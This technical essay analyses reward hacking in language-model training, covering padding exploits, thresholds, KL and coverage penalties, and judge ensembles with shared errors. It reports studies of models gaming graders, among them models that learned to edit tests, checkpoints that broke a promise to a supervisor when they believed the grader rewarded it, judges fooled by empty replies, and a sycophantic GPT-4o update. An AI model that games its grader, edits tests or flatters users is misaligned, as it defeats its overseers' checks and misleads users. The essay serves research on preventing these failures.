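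The simplest counterpart in reward training is to multiply every reward by b. Under the KL-penalized objective, this is equivalent to dividing β by b, so a slope of 0.59 has the same effect as raising β from 0.10 to 0.17. In the running example, the share of padded answers falls from 73% to 64%. The padded answer still ranks first, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

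A closer counterpart flattens only the part of the reward that is easy to game. Suppose 0.20 of padded B's score comes from padding. If the developer reduces the weight on that part to 0.4, B scores 0.58, below Answer A's 0.60, and the share of padded answers falls to 45%. Unlike a uniform deduction, this can change the ranking, but the developer has to be able to identify and separate the part of the score that responds to gaming.

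Wang and colleagues' threshold reward is steeper rather than flatter. This suits a designer who knows each response's true value, whereas Frankel and Kartik's designer sees only a score that some subjects have inflated more than others.

Under GRPO, multiplying every reward by 0.59 has almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor. A developer who wants the policy to respond less steeply has to raise β, the weight on the KL penalty, or reweight the parts of the reward. If she has dropped the KL penalty, she can only reweight.

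## When the trained policy does not best-respond

A designer who knows the manipulation cost can work out how far subjects could profitably raise their scores. Raising the threshold by that full amount is right only if every subject raises their score that far, which neither people nor trained policies reliably do.

### How many subjects game

Suppose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the true standard is 0.5, and everyone's reach is 0.20. A share q of subjects game whenever it would get them in, and the rest submit their work as it is. If Jury publishes a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.7, she wrongly accepts gamers with a quality between t − 0.2 and 0.5, and wrongly rejects honest subjects between 0.5 and t. Her error rate is

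q(0.7 − t) + (1 − q)(t − 0.5)

Raising t by 0.01 keeps out more undeserving gamers, which lowers the error by 0.01q. It also turns away more deserving honest subjects, which raises the error by 0.01(1 − q). The best threshold therefore jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 when q, the share of subjects who game, passes one half.

| Share who game | Error at 0.5 | Error at 0.6 | Error at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
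| 30% | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| 70% | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

A Jury with no idea of q can publish 0.6 and misjudge 10% of subjects in every case.

The jump depends on the standard being sharp, so that a subject at 0.49 certainly deserves rejection and one at 0.51 certainly deserves acceptance. In the earlier example based on Milli and colleagues' model, the score was instead the probability of a good outcome. Turning away someone with probability a then changes the expected error by 2a − 1, which is close to zero near the standard. Raising t slightly turns away honest subjects at t and gamers at t − 0.2, and the two effects balance when

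q(2(t − 0.2) − 1) + (1 − q)(2t − 1) = 0, which gives t = 0.5 + 0.2q

Here the best threshold rises steadily with the share who game. It reaches the full shift only when everyone does.

### What best response predicts about scores

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that best response is a poor model of how people behave. A best responder moves exactly to the threshold or stays put, so scores should pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show neither, although lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star.

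This evidence is indirect, and Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that different lenders may use different cutoffs. A field experiment in Kenya, which paid participants if an app predicted that they were high earners, is more direct. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see it often didn't change their behavior in the right direction at all.

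New York's high school exit exams are a partial exception. Before 2012, scores jumped at the passing marks because teachers were changing students' scores directly, and the jump disappeared after the state reformed grading. Best response may therefore be a better model of someone who controls the score precisely than of someone who can only study harder.

Even a few honest subjects can keep a designer who repeatedly retrains from settling on a threshold. Suppose 90% of subjects game and Jury starts with a threshold of 0.5. Gamers from 0.3 to 0.5 all move to exactly 0.5, and none of them deserves acceptance, so she raises the threshold just above 0.5. The gamers follow, and she keeps raising it slightly, rejecting more and more honest subjects who deserve acceptance. When the threshold reaches about 0.595, going back to 0.5 produces fewer errors on her latest data, so she resets it and the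 cycle starts again.

If everyone gamed, she could settle on a threshold of 0.6, where half of the pile deserves acceptance. But Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold is stable if any nonzero share of subjects, chosen at random, never games.

They also compare best response with a broad class of other models, in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth and lowering the threshold never causes an accepted person to be rejected. Under mild assumptions, best response implies the highest optimal threshold in the class, and so the highest social burden. In the example above, a designer who assumes best response publishes 0.7, the highest threshold she could need under any of these models.

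Their alternative is *noisy response*, in which each subject responds perfectly to a slightly wrong threshold. The errors are normally distributed, so some subjects overshoot and others fall short. Under this model, stable thresholds exist again, even if some subjects never game the classifier. A designer can often estimate the size of the errors from experiments on individuals, without deploying a classifier.

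In the example with a sharp standard, noisy responses eliminate the threshold shift. Half of the subjects who try to game aim too low and fail, so fewer than half of those below the threshold get in. This puts Jury on the same side of the jump as when q is below one half, and her best threshold is 0.5 however small the errors are. But with very small errors, any threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 misjudges close to 10% of subjects, so the choice hardly matters. The model also leaves out a precaution: subjects who know they may misjudge the threshold can aim a little higher.

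### People who misjudge what gaming is worth

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) trace the departures to known psychological biases. They draw on prospect theory, which holds that people choosing under uncertainty give losses more weight than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overrate small probabilities.

These biases can make a classifier that assumes rational subjects fail in opposite ways. In *over-defense*, the designer raises the threshold against gaming that never happens, for example because people who feel far from acceptance may give up even when gaming would benefit them. Some subjects who meet the true standard then fall below the raised threshold. In *under-defense*, people game more than a rational subject would, perhaps because they fear rejection or overrate their chances. Lv and colleagues prove that accuracy falls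 in either case if the mismatch is large compared with the classifier's existing error.

With a single score, moving further past the threshold than necessary does not change anyone's verdict. Under-defense therefore occurs only when people game even though it isn't worth it, which means they are willing to move further than the designer assumed. If they give up too early, they are willing to move less far than she assumed. Either error affects the threshold in the same way as misjudging the cost of gaming. Loss aversion can cause either one, depending on whether people dread the effort or the rejection, so a designer who knows only that people are loss-averse can't tell which way to move the threshold.

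### A policy that games some of the time

Training causes language models to depart from best response, partly through the KL penalty. A fully trained policy does best-respond to the reward minus the penalty, which is how Garrido-Merchán treats it. But relative to the reward alone, the policy makes a *quantal response*, in which better options are more likely and worse ones keep some probability.

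A short derivation connects this to the share q. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 to any answer whose score meets the threshold and 0 to any other. Each prompt has an answer whose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the policy can give it as written or pad it, which adds 0.20 to the score. The reference policy pads with probability p. Padding matters only on prompts where it would lift the answer over the threshold, and on those prompts the previous section's formula for the odds of an exploit, with an advantage of 1, gives

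odds of padding = (p / (1 − p)) · exp(1/β)

On these prompts, the policy acts like a population in which a share q of subjects game, where q is the probability that corresponds to these odds. If p is 1%, the results are:

| β | Share padded (q) | Error at a threshold of 0.5 | Error at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 20% | 0.1% |

The raised threshold over-corrects when β is large, because the policy leaves most deserving answers unpadded and those answers fail. The best threshold becomes 0.7 once β falls below 0.22.

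A quantal response also has no definite reach. Suppose that once in 10,000 answers, the reference policy produces a heavily padded version that adds 0.40 to the score. At a β of 0.2, the trained policy gives this version about 1.5% of the time on prompts with a quality between 0.3 and 0.5, and those answers pass a threshold of 0.7. This threshold is therefore too high for unpadded answers and too low for the few heavily padded ones.

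A conservative reward has the first problem only if it deducts the same amount from every answer, which is equivalent to raising the threshold. If the developer can recognize padding, she can deduct 0.20 from padded answers only and keep the threshold at 0.5. In the original example with one kind of padding, every answer then gets the right verdict at any β, because the deduction corrects the answer's score regardless of how often the policy pads. A deduction based on disagreement between reward models is less exact, but it can adapt to the optimizer. Hahami and colleagues' formula deducts σ²/(2β), so doubling β halves the deduction.

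### Training that stops early

Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches its optimum. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives that, apart from sampling noise, a training step changes a response's probability in proportion to that probability. Rare behavior therefore grows slowly at first.

In an idealized version of this process, each step multiplies the odds of padding by the same factor, such as exp(0.1). After k steps the odds have grown by a factor of exp(0.1k), the same as in a finished run with β = 10/k. The rows of the table above therefore also describe training after 20, 50 and 100 steps with no KL penalty. Padding reaches even odds after about 46 steps.

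A threshold of 0.7 over-corrects early in the run but is nearly perfect by step 100, even though the reward and the manipulation cost stay the same. A developer who tuned the threshold on a short trial run would choose 0.5, which would be badly wrong in a longer run.

Stopping training early does less harm with a conservative reward that ranks the honest answer above the padded one. Every step then moves probability toward the honest answer, so stopping early only limits the improvement. If the deduction is too small and the padded answer still ranks first, stopping early helps, because the policy has less time to learn to pad.

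### Behavior the policy has not sampled

A best responder considers every available move, but a policy in training learns only from the responses it produces. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the consequences with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be read off a response, such as flattery, the equation is

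change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the response's probability. Flattery spreads if training favors the responses that contain it, whether or not the flattery earned the reward. If no response contains flattery, s is always zero, so the covariance is zero and flattery cannot spread.

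Language models give nearly every response some probability, so the covariance is seldom exactly zero. A response can also become more likely without being sampled if it resembles one that was. The formula in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* accounts for this with a term that measures how strongly training on one response affects another. The change is still proportional to the unsampled response's probability, so a very rare response gains very little.

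Until the policy has sampled an exploit, q is effectively zero. During this period, a threshold of 0.7 rejects deserving answers on 20% of prompts without preventing any exploits. A deduction aimed at the exploit has no effect until the exploit appears, and then it applies immediately. A general deduction for unfamiliar responses can do harm before then, because it also penalizes good answers of a new kind.

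Soubki and colleagues also ran an experiment in which training seems to have led a model to an inferior strategy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. The share of hints that were correct varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. The researchers measured sycophancy by changing an incorrect hint and checking whether the model's answer changed to match it.

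Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every incorrect hint in the test. If they also followed the hints in training, those whose hints were right half the time earned about half of the available reward. A best responder would have done the arithmetic and earned all of it. Following the hint was presumably easier to discover than doing the arithmetic, since it was better than guessing among four options.

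Neither correction addresses this failure, because the reward for a correct answer contained no error for a conservative reward to discount, and no subject had inflated a score. Removing the hints or making them less reliable would change which behavior the training favors.

### Rewards that leave a margin

A designer can also choose a reward that still works if the follower responds imperfectly. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who adds rewards to a follower's environment, within a budget, to steer the follower through a sequence of decisions.

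In their simplest example, the follower walks across a grid toward one of two goals, worth 3 and 2. The leader may place a bonus of up to 1 on a square on the way to the lesser goal, and earns 1 if the follower visits that square. The full bonus makes both routes worth 3 to the follower, so the leader earns 1 or 0 depending on how the follower breaks the tie. With a budget of 1.2, the leader can make the route to the lesser goal worth 3.2, and the follower will still prefer it even after undervaluing the bonus by almost 0.2.

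Wu and colleagues call such a choice an *interior-point allocation*, meaning small changes to the added rewards do not change the follower's best response. In their main setting, where the leader is paid for visits to the squares that may hold a bonus, they prove that an interior-point allocation exists exactly when the leader can reach the best possible payoff without spending the whole budget. They also prove that if none exists, no optimal allocation is safe against ties.

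The margin also protects against a quantal response. The leader keeps at least this fraction of the best payoff:

1 − 2τ · log(A) / (b · (1 − γ))

In this formula, τ measures how irrational the follower is, A is the number of actions, γ is the discount on future rewards, and b is the gap between the follower's best and second-best payoffs from fixed plans. The follower behaves like a KL-penalized policy with coefficient τ and a reference policy that chooses every action equally often. With five actions, a discount of 0.9 and a gap of 1, the guarantee is 97% at τ = 0.001 and 68% at τ = 0.01, and it disappears above about τ = 0.03. The bound would be nearly uninformative for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, but it shows that a wider gap makes irrationality less harmful.

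Ties matter much more for a conservative reward than for a raised threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, only a subject with a quality of exactly 0.5 is indifferent to gaming. In reward training, a deduction that exactly cancels an exploit's advantage makes the policy indifferent every time the exploit is available. In the running example, where the padded Answer B scores 0.70, the honest Answer A scores 0.60 and β is 0.1, the results are:

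| Deduction from padded B | Reward for B | Share of padded B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 5% |

A deduction of 0.20 makes B's reward equal to its true quality, but the policy still produces B 27% of the time. A developer who wants to nearly eliminate padding at this β has to deduct more than the amount by which the score overstates B's quality. The extra deduction does no harm here because a better answer is available, but it would on prompts where the padded answer is the best one the policy can give.

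### Whether training produces policies that please the grader

In the calculations above, the developer gets q from the reference policy, β and the length of training. A capable model might also work out what its grader rewards and act on that directly, which would make it much more like Contestant, who reads the published rule and adapts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency *reward-seeking* and measures it by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

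They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic news articles, memos and papers that make opposite claims. For example, one copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents give the grader and users opposite preferences because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model has no such behavior to copy.

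The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The models sided with the grader more as training went on, averaged over three choices of coding style and 14 evaluations. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. Siding with the grader clearly increased on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

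In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership favored task completion, and the other favored honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
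| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A perfect best responder to the grader would show a gap of 100 points, so the late checkpoint comes much closer than the early one. The late checkpoint shifted mostly toward honesty. Its 87% rate was near its rate before it read any documents, and believing that the grader rewards honesty lowered that rate to 9%.

If these results hold more widely, policies get closer to best-responding as training continues, so a threshold chosen for an early checkpoint will correct too little at later ones. A conservative reward has a different weakness, because deducting reward for broken promises might train a policy to keep them only when it predicts that the grader is checking.

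Training on rewards that a model can cheat also seems to increase reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained them on coding tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points after this training, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5 it was 15 points, compared with 2. But a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that cheating does not imply reward-seeking, or the reverse. A model can learn one narrow trick for passing tests without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well when it expects the grader to reward good behavior.

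The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the measurement may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

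### Why the variety of training may matter

Models may also differ because they were trained differently. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it across several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could test the hypothesis in the essay *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

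The earlier idealized growth rule shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which the policy initially uses 1% of the time. Working out what the grader rewards earns the same reward in every environment, but suppose the policy initially does this only once in a million responses. Each step again multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by exp(0.1). A trick reaches even odds after 46 steps in its own environment, while the general strategy needs 138 steps, which can come from any environment.

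When training alternates between two environments, the tricks reach even odds after 92 steps in total, before the general strategy does. With four environments, they need 184 steps, so the general strategy reaches even odds first. This assumes that what the policy learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the others, which experiments would have to establish.

The difference matters for a developer who adds a new environment. A policy that knows only narrow tricks must discover a new one there, so q starts near zero and the raised threshold at first rejects good answers without any benefit. A policy that has learned to work out what the grader rewards may start with q near one, in which case the threshold needs its full shift from the first step.

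## Exploits the designer did not foresee

A threshold set for known exploits does not account for unforeseen ones. A conservative reward can still help against those, but only if the exploit produces unusual responses or makes the reward models disagree.

### When the scale runs out

In the running example, Jury expects padding, which can raise a score by at most 0.20, and publishes a threshold of 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75. Suppose subjects then discover an exploit that can raise a score by as much as 0.50. A threshold that keeps out every undeserving subject would now be 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05. No score can exceed 1, so Jury would refuse everyone at that threshold.

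If true quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the error rates are:

| Published threshold | Wrong verdicts if subjects use the exploit | Wrong verdicts if they only pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 30% (accepts everyone from 0.25) | 0% |
| 0.95 | 10% (accepts everyone from 0.45) | 20% |
| 1.00 | 5% (accepts everyone from 0.50) | 25% |
| 1.05 | 45% (refuses everyone) | 45% |

A threshold of 1.00 makes the fewest errors against the exploit, but Answer B can score exactly 1.00 and still be accepted. The scale extends only 0.45 above the true standard, so no threshold can fully offset an exploit that adds more than that. If an exploit lifts every answer to the top score, no threshold can separate good answers from bad ones. Many learned reward models have no maximum score, but graders that award marks or a simple pass do.

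Jury also has no reason to move the threshold until she learns of the exploit. Planning for a range of costs does not solve this, because the worst-case guarantee of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld covers only costs inside the assumed set. A threshold of 0.75 is best for a reach between 0.10 and 0.30, where it misjudges at most 10% of subjects, but it misjudges 30% with the exploit.

### Deductions that fall on anything rare

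A developer can discount every response that the data cover thinly without first listing the possible exploits. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves a guarantee for this approach in methods that sample responses from a reference policy and use an imperfect reward model to choose among them.

The guarantee depends on two quantities. The reward model's error, ε, is its root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. The coverage coefficient, C, of a policy π is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over π's own responses. A policy that always gives one particular response has C = 1/p, where p is the reference policy's probability of giving it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

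average error on π's responses ≤ ε · √C

For example, suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 responses, the reward model overrates it by 0.50, and all other scores are correct. Then ε is only 0.005, so the reward model looks accurate on ordinary responses. A policy that always used the exploit would have a C of 10,000, and the formula gives 0.005 · 100 = 0.50, the full error on the exploit.

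A developer who keeps C small therefore limits the damage from every error in the reward model, including errors nobody has imagined. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with β · (C − 1)/2, which changes the best policy to

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β}

Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier on a response's probability grows only linearly with its reward, rather than exponentially as under the KL penalty. The formula implies that the multiplier is at most 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward.

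Suppose the exploit scores 1.00 and every other response scores 0.60.

| β | Share of the exploit, KL penalty | Share of the exploit, coverage penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.02 | More than 99.9% | 0.2% |

The same β is not equally strict under both penalties, so the rows are not a fair comparison. But they show how differently the two penalties respond when a developer lowers β.

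Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β and enough samples, their method falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times ε · √C, where C depends on the comparison policy. They also prove that every method has cases where it loses at least a quarter of ε · √C, so theirs is the best possible up to a constant. Ordinary best-of-n sampling lacks this guarantee, and its worst-case loss grows roughly as ε · √n. In the example, it selects the exploit whenever the exploit is among the samples, which happens 0.1% of the time with ten samples and 63% of the time with 10,000.

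Their experiments on grade-school math problems match this. As the number of samples grew, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method rose and then stayed roughly level.

The best β depends on ε and C, which a developer may not know. Like the KL penalty, the method also suppresses rare good answers. If the best answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and ε is 0.005, the guarantee allows a loss of about 0.50, half the scale.

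### Exploits that look ordinary

The guarantee is also weak when an exploit is common, because ε is then large. In the running example, the reference policy gives padded Answer B half the time and the reward model overrates it by 0.20, so ε is 0.14. The theory suggests a β of about 0.1, ignoring constants. The resulting policy gives the padded answer 75% of the time, compared with 73% under the KL penalty.

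An unforeseen exploit can be as hard to distinguish from honest work as padding, which is well known. The deduction of Zhu and colleagues depends only on a response's features, so a fabricated proof with the same features as a valid one gets the same score and the same deduction. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe such responses as members of one equivalence class because the evaluator has discarded the information that would separate them. No correction computed from those features can recover that information.

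There is some encouraging evidence that exploits often look different from ordinary responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information that does not help predict human preferences. They compared its internal representations of responses from before and after reward training. Across four language models and 15 data sets, later responses that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers, while normal ones stayed close to the earlier responses. Penalizing distance from the earlier responses reduced the exploitation, and the researchers prove that this penalty is equivalent to a form of reward pessimism.

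However, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the exploitative responses. An exploit that GPT-4 missed would have counted as normal, so the result provides little evidence about the exploits that are hardest to recognize.

A newer method measures doubt with a single reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move before training pushed a response in the opposite direction. For a group of responses to one prompt, the answer is

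radius = |score − group mean| / distance of the response's features from the group average

If the weights may move by m, the method multiplies the response's influence on training by 1 − m/radius. For example, m might be 0.10 and an exploit might score 0.40 above the group mean. If the exploit's features lie 8 units from the average, the radius is 0.40/8 = 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training pushes against the exploit as hard as it would have pushed toward it without the method. If they lie 1 unit away, the radius is 0.40/1 = 0.40 and the exploit keeps 75% of its influence.

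This method had the highest win rate in most of the settings that Ono and colleagues tested, including comparisons with an ensemble. But it has the same limit, because an exploit that gains a lot of score through a small change in features looks trustworthy under its formula.

### Errors that every judge shares

Disagreement among reward models can reveal an exploit whose features look ordinary to any one of them. Afrin and Shihab work out what it cannot reveal. They write the score that judge j gives a response as

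score_j = q + b_j + e_j

Here q is the true quality, b_j is judge j's constant offset on the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies with the response and averages zero. A judge may be a reward model or a language model that grades responses. As the padding example showed, an error that all judges share does not affect their disagreement.

They prove that no one can identify shared error from the judges' scores alone. Take any function h of the response that averages zero, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error:

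(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j

Every score is the same as before, and so is every disagreement, but the judges' average error has changed by −h.

Five judges may all score answer A at 0.60 and a padded answer B at 0.70. Those scores are equally consistent with every judge being right and with every judge underrating A and overrating B by 0.10, in which case the true qualities are 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. More judges of the same kind would not settle which is true. The developer needs outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the judges err.

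If J judges each have error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean score's error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

If the errors of five judges each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the earlier bound on the winner's average overstatement is then √(2 · 0.6 · log K), apart from any constant offset.

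| Correlation | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Bound, K = 100 | Bound, K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.35 | 3.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.91 | 4.12 |

As the correlation between the judges' errors rises, the judges disagree less but their mean score becomes less reliable. A rule that deducts for disagreement therefore deducts the most, on average, where the mean is most reliable.

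At a correlation of 0.5, adding judges cannot reduce the error variance below 0.5. The bound for an unlimited panel and 10,000 candidates is therefore 3.03, the same as for a single judge and 100 candidates.

These bounds assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and an unforeseen exploit can violate that assumption. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 contains an exploit that every judge overrates by 10 units. The exploit adds only 0.01 to the error variance, so a developer who estimated the variance from a few hundred responses would almost certainly miss it. A search over 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one with the exploit, and the overstatement is then about three times the bound in the table.

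Afrin and Shihab's audits suggest that real judges share much of their error. Their panel of four reward models from three model families was equivalent, by their measure, to about 1.5 independent judges. When the panel picked the best of 32 responses, the winner's score overstated its quality by 0.80 standardized units for one language model and 0.69 for another, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single judge. The choices themselves improved less, with the quality gap between the winner and the best available response falling from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

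That comparison also changed which judges were on the panel, so it does not isolate the effect of panel size. A later audit on math problems isolated that effect by testing every possible panel of five judges. In that audit, going from one judge to five reduced the overstatement by 0.107.

Eisenstein and colleagues had already found specific exploits that whole ensembles shared. Their ensemble had five members, each built on a model pretrained separately with its own random seed. They compared responses before and after reward training:

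- About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

The lists are the most worrying case because a designer could not have foreseen the problem from the share of lists among preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the data, but far from the data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Pretraining the members separately did help. Summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling won 90% of comparisons with the starting model when the ensemble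 members were pretrained separately, 87.3% when they shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

### A test from a failed training run

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an exploit they discovered when a training run collapsed. A language model judge compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no, and a yes earned a reward of 1. The policy stopped solving problems and produced only a generic opening phrase. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them.

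Other judges had the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty responses of this kind on questions from many subjects. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed run, accepted them 51% of the time on average. Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%.

A raised threshold could not have stopped this exploit. The reward has only two values, and an accepted empty response gets the same 1 as a correct solution, so any threshold that excludes the empty response also excludes the correct solution.

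Taking more votes can help or hurt, depending on how they are combined. If a judge accepts an empty response 70% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five votes accepts it 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting was unreliable and sometimes made the problem worse. Requiring a unanimous vote, which amounts to taking the minimum of an ensemble, would lower the acceptance rate to 17%. A unanimous panel also never accepts a response more often than its strictest member does. A panel that included o1 would accept any of the ten responses at most 3.4% of the time on these questions. But the developer would have had to include a resistant judge before knowing which exploits it needed to resist.

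A penalty on rare responses would probably have worked best, and nobody would have needed to know what the exploit was. The policy's KL divergence rose sharply during the collapse, so the empty responses were unlike what the reference policy normally produced. If the reference policy gave them once in 10,000 responses, Huang and colleagues' coverage penalty, with β at 0.02, would have kept their share at or below about 0.5%.

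### Finding exploits and removing them

Afrin and Shihab's result implies that a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, and this evidence is useful only if it does not contain the same error. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where the outside evidence did contain the same error. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model liked it.

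The trial measured users' approval, as the new reward did, so it could hardly have exposed the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and their impression, though vague, was better evidence because it came from a different source. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

People also noticed the exploit described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), but finding the cause took months. After GPT-5.1's release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. Investigators traced this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets they audited, the reward scored responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions, but the pattern had also spread to responses without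 it. Later training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced it. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and developed the same pattern.

Automated checks are faster, but they have errors of their own. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in a single outside judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Two outside judges with independent errors can correct for this. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, one noisy outside judge gave an estimate of 1.626 and a pair gave 0.623. Independent errors are hard to get in practice. The scores of two real outside judges had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Even on math, where exact answers are available, Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful guarantee would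 take around 100,000 pairs of responses, and they had 80.

Developers can also search for exploits before training the policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a system to find poor responses that a reward model scores highly, then adds them to the reward model's training data. Reward training became more stable and gave better results, but took about three times the usual amount of computation. The search relies on an ensemble to identify poor responses, so it can miss an exploit that every member scores highly, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

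*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that policies trained on adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to the reference policy than those trained on the ordinary reward model, and that they produced better-rated responses. Both results support searching for exploits in advance, but neither shows that the search finds the most important kinds.

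Once a developer knows about an exploit, retraining the judge can be very effective. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. New judges trained on the combined data accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, none of which had appeared in the added data. The larger judge still accepted one of them about 5% of the time on a set of general reasoning questions. The smaller judge's verdicts agreed closely with people's on ordinary responses, so it had not just learned to reject everything.

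Retraining can also make a failed threshold work again. In the example at the start of this section, no threshold below 1.05 was safe because the exploit added 0.50. If retraining cut that gain to 0.05, padding would again give the largest gain, and 0.75 would again be the right threshold.

But this remedy works only on exploits that someone has found. Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator keep adapting to each other, they can end up sharing a blind spot instead of removing it. Retraining on the policy's latest responses does not prevent this if the people or models that label those responses have the same blind spot.
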